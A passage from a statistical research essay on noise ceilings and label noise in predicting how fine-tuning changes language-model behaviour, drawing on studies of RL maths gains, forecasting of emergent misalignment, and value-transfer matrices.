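Eight of the runs started from a small DeepSeek model and ten from a small Qwen model. Most used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training rewards correct answers. Duan produced two of the DeepSeek runs by training the model to imitate a model from one of the other six, and took the rest from public releases. The analysis covers problems that the original model solved at least once but in no more than about a tenth of its attempts. That left 156 problems for the DeepSeek model and 249 for the Qwen model, and each trained model attempted every problem 64 times.

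| | DeepSeek model | Qwen model |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling, runs from unrelated families | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Same, with a separate baseline for each half | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Best score from signals available before training | 0.52 | 0.45 |
| Share of explainable variance captured | 0.30 | 0.24 |

In principle, one can therefore predict fairly well which problems improve. The lower ceilings are more trustworthy because they exclude the shared baseline error. The result also held for problems from 2025 and 2026 competitions, where the ceiling was 0.89 for both models before that error was excluded.

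Reinforcement learning mostly helped the two original models with different problems. Across 152 problems that both could sometimes solve, their average gains had a correlation of only 0.25, with a 95% interval from 0.09 to 0.42. The ceilings for these problems were 0.90 and 0.91, so noise would reduce a perfect correlation only to about 0.82. Dividing 0.25 by 0.82 to correct for noise gives 0.31, or 0.37 with the lower ceilings of 0.80 and 0.84.

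The obvious predictors correlated only weakly with the gains. The original model's solve rate on a problem had a correlation of 0.19 for the DeepSeek model and 0.29 for the Qwen model. The probability the model assigned to a correct solution did no better overall, at 0.26 and 0.18. The best predictor was how often a larger model from the same family solved the problem, and combining all the predictors did not improve on it.

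With ceilings of 0.95 for all runs and 0.91 for the shared baseline, the predictor captures 0.30 and 0.24 of what could be predicted. With ceilings of 0.80 and 0.84, these shares rise to roughly 0.42 and 0.29. The predictor misses more than half of what could be predicted in every case.

The same signals captured 0.54 and 0.58 of the explainable variance in final accuracy, measured after training. These shares already account for noise, so the lower noise in final accuracy can't explain why they are about twice as high. Final accuracy is easier to predict because it still reflects the original model's ability.

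**Another trained model as the predictor.** Duan also used the gains of one existing checkpoint to predict those of a new run from a different family. This beat everything else:

| Predictor of a single new run | DeepSeek model | Qwen model |
|---|---|---|
| One existing checkpoint | 0.52 | 0.34 |
| Larger model's success rate | 0.38 | 0.22 |
| All signals combined | 0.33 | 0.17 |

Some of the checkpoint's advantage comes from the shared baseline. With separate baselines, the checkpoint still ranked first, but by a smaller margin. Its score fell to 0.37 for the DeepSeek model and 0.28 for the Qwen model, compared with 0.28 and 0.21 for the larger model's success rate.

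A checkpoint is a noisy predictor of a noisy target, so these scores can test the formula √(RX × RY). In a separate analysis of the DeepSeek runs that allowed related runs, one run predicted another at 0.54. If 0.54 is the reliability of a single run, the average of two, four or seven runs should predict a new run at 0.62, 0.67 and 0.69. Duan measured 0.62, 0.66 and 0.67. Averaging infinitely many runs should still reach only √0.54, or 0.73, because the new run has its own noise.

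A high ceiling shows only that some effect is reproducible, and that effect may be unimportant. The original Qwen model often failed to put its final answer in the required box, and training fixed that. Duan's main analysis leaves out the problems where this happened most. Including them raises the share of a single run's variance common to all runs from 36% to 87%, and much of the extra agreement presumably comes from answer format.

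### One dataset, several ceilings

Duan's replicates are whole training recipes, so his ceiling applies to predicting how this sort of training generally affects a given model. The ceiling is different for someone who can read the training data of one particular run and wants to predict that run's result.

In the illustrative variance components from the analysis of honesty, the total variance is 101.5 with one training run and 50 prompts per trait. How much of it counts as signal depends on what a repeat measurement would resample, so the possible ceilings can be far apart.

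| Drawn afresh in a repeat | Signal | Ceiling | Share captured by a score of 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 100.0 | 0.99 | 0.21 |
| Seeds | 70.3 | 0.83 | 0.29 |
| Seeds and dataset versions | 50.3 | 0.70 | 0.41 |
| Seeds, dataset versions, base models and prompts | 40.0 | 0.63 | 0.51 |

Every row uses the same data and the same predictor, but the share of explainable variance that the predictor captures ranges from a fifth to a half. A paper that reports a ceiling without saying what varied omits the most important detail.

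A predictor that reads the actual training data should be judged against the second ceiling, 0.83. Its input includes the peculiarities of that dataset version and usually identifies the base model, so it could in principle predict the effects of both, but not the effect of the seed. Drawing new prompts as well makes almost no difference here. If the predictor were judged against 0.70 instead, a very good score of 0.75 would wrongly appear impossible.

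A predictor given only the name of the trait, such as "brevity", has no information about which brevity dataset someone used, so its ceiling is 0.70 for a known base model. A predictor given the model's activations from partway through training has information about the seed too, so its ceiling could be as high as 0.99.

The ceiling may still need to be lower than the predictor's information suggests, depending on the claim the predictor is used to support. If a researcher uses a predictor that reads the data to argue that brevity training in general harms honesty, correctly forecasting the quirks of one dataset is no evidence for that claim.

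More runs also raise the ceiling. With three seeds on each dataset, the second ceiling rises from 0.83 to 0.93, and a predictor's raw score should rise in proportion even if the predictor hasn't improved.

Repeats of a measurement can differ for reasons other than noise. Neuroscientists also face this problem when they judge models of brain activity, because two people watching the same film really do respond differently. Maier and colleagues derived what the usual methods estimate in this case. A split-half ceiling for the average response is too low, because the method treats real differences between repeats as noise. The shortfall shrinks as the number of repeats grows. Noise shared between repeats makes the ceiling too high.

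The honesty example shows the first problem. Suppose a researcher averages results across three versions of the dataset, each with its own seed, on one base model. Comparing the versions gives a ceiling of 0.86. But a predictor that has read all three datasets could also forecast how their peculiarities affect the average, so its real ceiling is 0.92 and 0.86 is only a lower bound.

Maier and colleagues also found an upward bias when the signal is weak and there are few stimuli. This happens because negative estimates are set to zero before the square root is taken, while estimates that are too high by chance are kept.

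### Yes-or-no targets

Chen and colleagues forecast whether a failure will emerge, so their target is a label instead of a number. To set the label, they give the original and the fine-tuned model the same 200 multiple-choice questions, each with one misaligned option, and sample 20 answers to each question. The failure counts as having emerged if

- the share of misaligned answers rose significantly across the 200 questions; and
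- the average rise exceeds a floor, which depends on how much the same model drifted after training on six harmless factual datasets.

The floor is the average drift plus a multiple of its standard deviation. Chen and colleagues chose the multiple for each model so that harmless datasets held back from the calculation would cross the floor at most 5% of the time.

One language model investigates the dataset and writes a report, and another rates how strongly the data pushes towards misbehaviour. A simple statistical model combines these ratings with how often the failure emerged in other training runs and how often the original model already showed it to produce a forecast. The failure emerged in 22% of the 426 test cases, which involve five models and nine datasets from outside the forecaster's training set.

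The forecaster had an AUROC of 0.801 and a balanced accuracy of 69.7%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on positive cases and the accuracy on negative cases, so guessing gives 50%. When Chen and colleagues simply asked leading language models for a forecast, the models had AUROCs between 0.48 and 0.65.

Part of the 0.801 comes from knowing how common each failure is. A forecast that uses only each failure's usual frequency scores 0.713, but it gives every dataset the same prediction for a given failure, so it scores exactly 0.5 within a single failure mode. The full forecaster scores 0.79 within a single failure mode, so reading the data clearly helps.

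Results from weaker models trained on the same data were less useful than in Duan's study. They raised the AUROC of the language models' forecasts to between 0.72 and 0.76, below 0.801. That fits Duan's finding that gains carry over much better between runs on the same base model than between different base models.

**Wrong labels lower the best possible score.** Suppose each label has a 10% chance of being flipped, and half the labels are positive. A forecaster that knows every true answer would agree with 90% of the labels in each class, so 90% is the highest balanced accuracy any forecaster can expect.

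With 22% positive labels, the limit is much lower. Take 1,000 cases, of which 154 are truly positive and 846 truly negative. After the flips, 139 of the true positives still have a positive label, and so do 85 of the true negatives. The perfect forecaster now agrees with only 139 of the 224 positive labels, or 62%, along with 98% of the negative ones. Its balanced accuracy is 80%. Its AUROC is 0.80 too, because for forecasts with only two values the measures are equal. Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2026), in *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC*, give a general formula, which leads to these limits:

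| Labels flipped | Best score, 50% positive | Best score, 22% positive |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| 5% | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 15% | 0.85 | 0.69 |

Chen and colleagues calculated balanced accuracy on a test set resampled to have equal numbers of positive and negative cases. Resampling doesn't restore the higher limit, because the labels are flipped beforehand and the resampled set still contains the wrong ones.

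If one in ten of the labels were wrong at random, the forecaster's AUROC of 0.801 would already be the highest score possible. So it matters a lot how repeatable the labels are.

Chen and colleagues tested how repeatable the labels are by simulating new sets of answers from the same trained models. This flipped 2.2% of all labels and 5.9% of the positive ones, which would put the ceiling on a predictor's score at about 0.96. They report no retraining with new seeds, so that figure leaves out variation between training runs, which is the noise that matters for a predictor that has read the data.

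Other evidence also suggests that the labels aren't fixed. One of the six harmless datasets used to calculate the floor was also a test dataset, and recalculating the floor without it turned 8 of the 426 labels from negative to positive. The 426 labels also come from only 27 fine-tuned models, so one unusual seed could change several of them. Chen and colleagues split the variance of the labels in their training cases by source and attribute 40% to the interaction between model and dataset, but they note that this share includes label noise.

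The forecaster's AUROC of 0.801 in *Alignment Forecasting* puts a rough limit on how many labels can be wrong. If every label is equally likely to be wrong, that score is hard to reach with more than about 10% wrong labels, or 12% after allowing for chance. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, two seeds gave different verdicts for 3 of 12 models. That would correspond to about 15% wrong labels and a maximum AUROC of about 0.69, well below 0.801. The labels in *Alignment Forecasting* must be more stable than those in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, or their errors must be unevenly spread.

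Errors are probably uneven, because the label of a case far above the floor won't change with the seed, while a borderline case's label easily might. Suppose 80% of cases always get the same label and the other 20% are coin tosses. Whichever label we treat as correct for each coin-toss case, 10% of all labels will still be wrong on average. But a good predictor can give the borderline cases an intermediate probability, which raises the best possible AUROC to 0.97, compared with 0.80 when errors are spread evenly.

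To find the real limit, one would retrain on each dataset with several seeds and record how often each label comes out positive. If *η* is that probability for one case and *θ* is its average over all cases, Ushio and colleagues show that the best balanced accuracy is

1 − average of ½ × min(*η*/*θ*, (1 − *η*)/(1 − *θ*)).

With one seed per case, every *η* is 0 or 1 and the formula gives a perfect 1, however much noise there is. Two seeds still aren't enough, because even two coin tosses match half the time.

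Combining the seeds into a single label to reduce noise can change what the label measures. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (Chakma, Sakib and colleagues, 2026) studied labels that mark training problems as too hard for a model, based on a limited number of attempts. The labels reproduced poorly, and combining them across seeds could change which problems were selected. Requiring a failure to emerge on both seeds, for example, creates a stricter label. Averaging the measured effects first and then applying the threshold once avoids this.

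### Dividing by the ceiling or printing it beside the score

When several predictors are scored on the same target, dividing their scores by its ceiling doesn't change their ranking. It can help when the targets differ. A score of 0.45 on a target with a ceiling of 0.5 may well be more impressive than a higher raw score of 0.6 on a target with a ceiling of 0.95.

But an imprecise estimate of the ceiling makes the ratio imprecise too. In the earlier example of six training sets with three seeds each, the reliability of a single run was 0.625, with an interval from 0.15 to 0.93. The ceiling could therefore be anywhere from 0.39 to 0.96, and a score of 0.45 could be anywhere from 47% to 116% of it. When reliability is close to zero, the ratio fails for the same reason as the correction that Li and Ni tested, because dividing by the ceiling is mathematically the same operation, a correction for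 noise in the target alone.

Dividing a score by the ceiling also hides which ceiling was used. In the honesty example, a score of 0.45 becomes 0.54 if only seeds vary when the ceiling is estimated, and 0.72 if everything varies. Two papers could therefore both report a "normalised score" but use quite different ceilings.

Guessing gives an AUROC or balanced accuracy of 0.5, so progress toward the ceiling should be measured from there. If the ceiling is 0.96, a forecaster with an AUROC of 0.801 covers about 65% of the distance from 0.5 to the ceiling. Dividing 0.801 by 0.96 gives 83%, which is misleading because guessing would get 52% by the same calculation.

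It is safer to report the raw score first, alongside the ceiling, its interval and the facets that varied. Readers can then divide by the ceiling themselves if they trust it. If the ceiling is only a lower bound, Maier and colleagues recommend reporting a range from the raw score to the divided score, capped at 1. For a score of 0.45 and a ceiling of at least 0.83, that range is 0.45 to 0.54.

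## Applying the procedure to a study of how trained values transfer

Liu and colleagues trained one model for each combination of value, base model and method. Their appendices give the learning rates, batch sizes and sources of the training data, but no results from a second seed. The intervals around their correlations come from resampling existing measurements, so they don't include variation from retraining. These data are therefore not enough to calculate a proper noise ceiling. But the study produced eight versions of the same matrix, from four base models and two training methods, and the published comparisons between them considerably narrow the range of plausible ceilings.

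### Scores for five kinds of value vector

Liu and colleagues compared five ways of representing a value as a vector. The weakest was a sentence embedding of the value's written description, with an overall correlation of 0.05. Using the same text model to embed example replies for and against the value worked much better, so the descriptions were a large part of the problem. Another method fine-tunes one copy of the model towards the value and another away from it, then takes the difference between their weights.

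The two best methods use the model's activations. A persona vector is the average activation during replies that support a value minus the average during replies that oppose it. The gradient method estimates the direction in which DPO training on such replies would push the activations. The best activation-based score was 0.45.

Noise in the persona vectors explains little of why the correlation is 0.45 rather than 1. Liu and colleagues calculated the similarities between persona vectors in different models, and the resulting tables had an average correlation of 0.84 with one another. If 0.84 is roughly the reliability of a single table, removing all the noise from the predictor would raise the correlation only to 0.45 / √0.84 = 0.49.

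### What the published ceiling limits

Liu and colleagues also report ceilings of 0.86 to 0.92 for the eight matrices. These exist because the similarity between two vectors is the same in both directions, while honesty training may affect privacy differently than privacy training affects honesty. To measure how much this limits prediction, they correlated each matrix with a symmetric version of itself. They correctly describe the result as a limit on symmetric predictors, but a reader who sees "ceiling" above a row of scores could easily mistake it for a noise ceiling.

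The formula for this symmetry ceiling shows why it isn't one. Each cell off the diagonal has a mirror image, in which the trained and evaluated values change places. Let *v* be the variance of the cells and *c* the correlation between cells and their mirror images. The mirror images are the same numbers in another order, so their variance is also *v*. The symmetric copy replaces each cell with the average of the cell and its mirror image. Then

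- the covariance between a cell and that average is (*v* + *cv*) / 2;
- the variance of the average is (*v* + *v* + 2*cv*) / 4, which is also (*v* + *cv*) / 2.

Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives

symmetry ceiling = √((1 + *c*) / 2).

A symmetric matrix has *c* = 1 and a ceiling of 1. In a matrix of pure noise, cells are unrelated to their mirror images, so *c* is 0 and the ceiling is √½, or 0.71. (As a Spearman correlation, it would be about 0.69 if the noise is normally distributed.) No predictor would score above zero on average on such a matrix. The symmetric copy scores this high only because each of its values is the average of two cells, one of which is the cell it has to match.

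### A lower limit on reliability

The symmetry ceiling still provides some information about noise. For the overall ceiling of 0.89, solving the formula for *c* gives 2 × 0.89² − 1 = 0.58. A cell and its mirror image come from two models trained on different data, and Liu and colleagues scored them on almost entirely different scenarios. The errors in the two cells should therefore be close to independent, so noise can only lower *c*. If the true effects were perfectly symmetric, *c* would equal the reliability of the matrix, and any asymmetry in them means that the reliability is higher than *c*.

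So the reliability of a typical matrix is probably at least 0.58. The DPO matrices have symmetry ceilings of 0.90 to 0.92, so their reliability is at least 0.62. The SFT matrices have ceilings of 0.86 and 0.87, so their reliability is at least about 0.48.

At a reliability of 0.58, a score of 0.45 captures 0.45² / 0.58 = 35% of the explainable variance. With no noise, the same score would capture 20%. Even before looking at agreement between models, we can conclude that the best predictor probably misses about two thirds or more of the variance it could explain.

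This argument assumes that Liu and colleagues calculated the ceiling only on the 49 values that appear as both rows and columns, since the other 17 columns have no matching rows. It also assumes that errors in training and evaluation are unrelated. That may not hold because a single model, Qwen-3.6-27B, wrote the SFT replies, labelled the DPO pairs, wrote the test scenarios and judged the answers. If it made the same error about a value each time, that error, rather than true signal, could make a cell and its mirror image agree.

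### Agreement between the eight matrices

Liu and colleagues publish the correlation between every pair of matrices. Sorting the 28 pairs by what they have in common gives:

| Pairs of matrices | Pairs | Mean correlation | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both DPO, different base models | 6 | 0.91 | 0.89 to 0.93 |
| Both SFT, different base models | 6 | 0.90 | 0.87 to 0.94 |
| DPO and SFT, same base model | 4 | 0.65 | 0.60 to 0.69 |
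| DPO and SFT, different base models | 12 | 0.65 | 0.58 to 0.68 |

Surprisingly, the last two rows show that two matrices from the same base model agree no better across methods than two from different base models. Family makes no visible difference either. Within a method, pairs average 0.91 whether they come from the same family or different ones. By contrast, on the maths problems that Duan studied, the correlation between the gains of two base models was only 0.25. But those base models had gone through different training runs on different data, while the four models here all trained on the same datasets.

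The correlations can be converted into rough shares of variance. Suppose each matrix has a variance of 1 and is the sum of three uncorrelated parts: one common to all eight matrices, one common to the four from the same method, and one unique to that matrix. Matrices from different methods share only the first part, so its share of the variance equals their correlation, about 0.65. Matrices from the same method, which correlate at 0.91, also share the second part, so its share is 0.91 − 0.65 = 0.26. The remaining 0.09 covers everything else, including the seed, the sampled replies and any real peculiarities of the base model.

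"Method" again means the whole recipe, so the 0.26 could come from the training data, the starting model, or the algorithm.

| What changes in a repeat | Variance that reappears | Ceiling | Share captured by 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model and seed | 0.91 | 0.95 | 22% |
| Base model, seed, method and training data | 0.65 | 0.81 | 31% |

The lower ceiling better suits a claim about how values transfer in general. It also suits the predictor's inputs, because the vectors come from generic example replies and contain no information about the datasets. When Liu and colleagues built the vectors from the actual DPO training pairs instead, the persona vectors improved slightly, by an amount that could be chance, and the gradient vectors got significantly worse. Access to the training data therefore wasn't enough to bring these methods closer to the higher ceiling.

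A symmetric predictor is subject to both limits. If the 0.09 is all noise and unrelated between mirror cells, half of it ends up in the symmetric part of the matrix, where it inflates the symmetry ceiling. Removing that half gives √(0.89² − 0.045) = 0.86, the highest score a symmetric predictor could expect with the same data and method. A score of 0.45 captures 27% of the variance that such a predictor could explain. Asymmetry makes up about 0.21 of the total variance, and noise accounts for only 0.045 of that 0.21. Most of the asymmetry is therefore real, and a predictor that treated the two directions differently could capture some of it.

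Another, much simpler benchmark is to predict a new matrix from one measured with a different method, different data and a different base model. This prediction scores 0.65. An existing trained model was also the best guide in Duan's study. Training dozens of models to predict the behavior of dozens of others saves no work the first time, but it shows that predictions can be far better than 0.45.

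### Reasons to distrust the 0.91

The matrices could share errors in several ways, which would make the agreement between models too high. All eight use the same 11,188 scenarios, so an undetected fault in the scenarios would distort every matrix in a similar way and look like signal. Liu and colleagues describe one fault that they caught. In 1,240 scenarios, the user's message referred to something missing, such as an essay, because the model that was supposed to write it had refused. They repaired 952 of these scenarios and dropped the rest.

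We can bound the random part of this error. Average adherence over 340 scenarios has a standard error of at most 0.027, so the difference between two such averages has a standard error of at most 0.038. In the DPO matrix for Qwen-3-8B, the plain differences off the diagonal have an average size of 0.10. Their mean square is therefore at least 0.01, while the mean square of the error is at most 0.0015, or 15% of that. Even if the reliability of 0.91 counted all of this error as signal, reliability with new scenarios would still be about 0.76, and the predictor would capture 27%. The calculation treats scenarios as independent and can't detect a bias they all share.

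The earlier pilot points to a similar figure. In *may research note*, retraining the same model on new divisions of the data gave a correlation of 0.8, lower than the 0.91 between different models in the larger study. The two numbers measure different noise, because each new division in the pilot changed the training examples and the test prompts, which the larger study held constant across base models. The pilot's matrix was also very small. The note calls 0.8 a ceiling, but it is a reliability, and the ceiling is its square root, 0.89. With a reliability of 0.8, a score of 0.45 would capture 25% of the explainable variance.

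The shared training data are harder to deal with. All four DPO models for a value learned from the same 4,000 pairs, so any quirk of those pairs appears in all four matrices and counts as signal. The DPO and SFT datasets don't overlap in this way, so their quirks can't contribute to the 0.65. The reliability of a matrix across datasets of the same kind is therefore probably between 0.65 and 0.91, depending on how much of the 0.26 gap comes from quirks and how much from the training method. Over that range, the predictor captures between 22% and 31% of the signal that would carry over to a new dataset.

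Other problems make the agreement too low. Real differences between base models count as noise in the 0.91, although they would be signal in a claim about one named model. If variance were divided between base models and seeds as it was in Yang and Park's random sample, only about 0.02 of the remaining 0.09 would be noise. Their small geography models are a weak guide to Olmo and Qwen, but the split matters little here, because moving the whole 0.09 from noise to signal lowers the captured share only from 22% to 20%.

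Finally, all these correlations compare ranks, which don't divide neatly into a true part and an error. Kitagawa, Nybom and Stuhler (2018), in *Measurement Error and Rank Correlations*, point out that stretching a scale leaves a rank correlation unchanged but can break the assumption that errors are independent of true values. The generalization matrix has this problem because dividing by the room left to move makes the noise depend on the starting adherence. Their correction for rank correlations cut the mean squared error by 50% to 85% in samples of 1,000, but they developed it for independent observations, and the matrix's cells share rows and columns.

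A rough conversion suggests that the problem is small here. If the cells were normally distributed, Spearman correlations of 0.45, 0.65 and 0.91 would correspond to Pearson correlations of 0.47, 0.67 and 0.92. The captured shares would be 24% with the same method and data, and 33% across methods.

### How much of the agreement concerns particular pairs

Row and column effects may account for much of the 0.91, since Liu and colleagues calculated the correlations on whole matrices.

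For Qwen-3-8B with DPO, the average score was 0.33 for the trained value and 0.18 for other values. The 0.18 doesn't show that training on one value generally helps the rest, because it averages the sizes of the changes and ignores their signs, and some of the changes were large losses. The lowest cell is −0.70 as a plain difference, −0.79 under the new formula and −6.20 under the old one. All three numbers are consistent with a single case, in which adherence to a value fell from about 0.89 to 0.19 after training on something else.

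General improvement is in fact close to impossible in this evaluation. Every scenario sets two values against each other, and a response that favours one works against the other. If the two scores mirror each other exactly, average adherence over all scenarios is always one half. Training can then raise some values only by lowering others, so row effects on the plain differences should be close to zero. (Dividing by the room left to move could bring some of them back.)

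Column effects could still be large, but the symmetry ceiling limits them too. In a matrix made up only of column effects, a cell and its mirror image depend on different evaluated values and are practically unrelated, so the symmetry ceiling would be about 0.71, the same as for pure noise. The measured matrices have a *c* of about 0.58. If row effects are negligible, the interaction must account for that 0.58, which leaves at most 42% of the variance for column effects and noise combined. Even small row effects would weaken this conclusion if they were positively correlated with the column effects, for instance if the values that rise most often were also the ones that help others most when trained.

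However, the interaction may be less specific than it sounds. Some of the 66 values favour compliance, such as helping with low-risk requests without extra warnings, or not assuming that a question about computer security is malicious. Others favour restraint, such as defaulting to caution in unclear situations. If training on any compliance value raised all the other compliance values and lowered the cautious ones, the matrix would be highly symmetric and nearly the same in every model. Subtracting row and column means would not remove that pattern, so a predictor could do fairly well just by classifying each value as favouring compliance or restraint.

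Olmo's shift towards fewer refusals after DPO may be such a pattern. In *Where do LLM values come from?*, Sun, Conmy and Engels (2026) rebuilt their evaluation so that no reference answer was a refusal. Value changes still correlated with refusal, though less strongly, which suggests a broader difference between cautious and permissive models.

One result suggests that persona vectors contain more than column effects. Liu and colleagues used them to sort values into four groups, then normalised the matrix's columns and checked whether values in the same group had similar rows. Across the eight matrices, the grouping fitted 2.61 standard deviations better than random groups of the same sizes, compared with 0.95 for an existing taxonomy based on text embeddings. But four groups are coarse, and a contrast between compliance and caution could produce much of this fit.

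A researcher can check this without new training by subtracting the row and column means from the eight matrices, recalculating all 28 correlations, and scoring the predictor again on what is left. Removing the strongest single pattern as well, then recalculating the correlations and the predictor's score, would show how much of the 0.45 depends on one broad contrast. If the predictor's score fell much more than the agreement between matrices, its success would have come mainly from the removed patterns.

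### The smallest useful set of new runs

A proper noise ceiling does require retraining, because resampling scenarios would miss the kind of variation between seeds that Kirouane and Petrocheilos found. But repeating all 392 models in the comparison between methods would be excessive. One base model and 20 of the 49 values, chosen at random, would be enough for a first estimate:

| New runs | Method | Seed | Training data | Reliability estimated |
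|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | SFT | new | new | for a claim about this kind of data |
| 20 | SFT | new | same | for a claim about this dataset |
| 20 | DPO | new | same | for a claim about this dataset |

The minimum is the first 20 runs, about 5% of those 392. The researcher would test the new models on new scenarios, retest the starting model on them, and correlate the 20 new rows with the 20 old ones. The square root of that correlation is the ceiling. At a reliability of 0.8, the ceiling would be 0.89. Its standard error would be about 0.05 under the pessimistic assumption that a whole row provides only as much information as one independent cell. That is precise enough to judge a score of 0.45.

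Measuring the starting model again matters because a shared baseline would make the ceiling too high, as it did in Duan's study. A new judge from outside the Qwen family would also help, since Qwen-3.6-27B wrote or labelled the training data and judged the answers. The researcher can also test the 20 old models with the new scenarios and judge, which takes no training, to see how much of any disagreement comes from those two changes.

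The other 40 runs separate the effect of the seed from the effect of the dataset. If SFT results agree much more closely when the dataset is held fixed, then the dataset's quirks are a large source of noise, and a predictor given the data can reach higher accuracy than one given only the value's name.

The table leaves out new DPO data because the public datasets have too few unused pairs. They contained 275,377 pairs relevant to at least one value, and the original runs used 196,000. The remaining 79,377 would not quite fill 20 new sets of 4,000, even if every pair suited a value that needed it. A researcher could instead split each existing set in half and train a separate model on each half, which would take 40 more runs. Quirks in the data average out less in 2,000 pairs than in 4,000, so the correlation between the halves would probably underestimate the reliability of the full sets.
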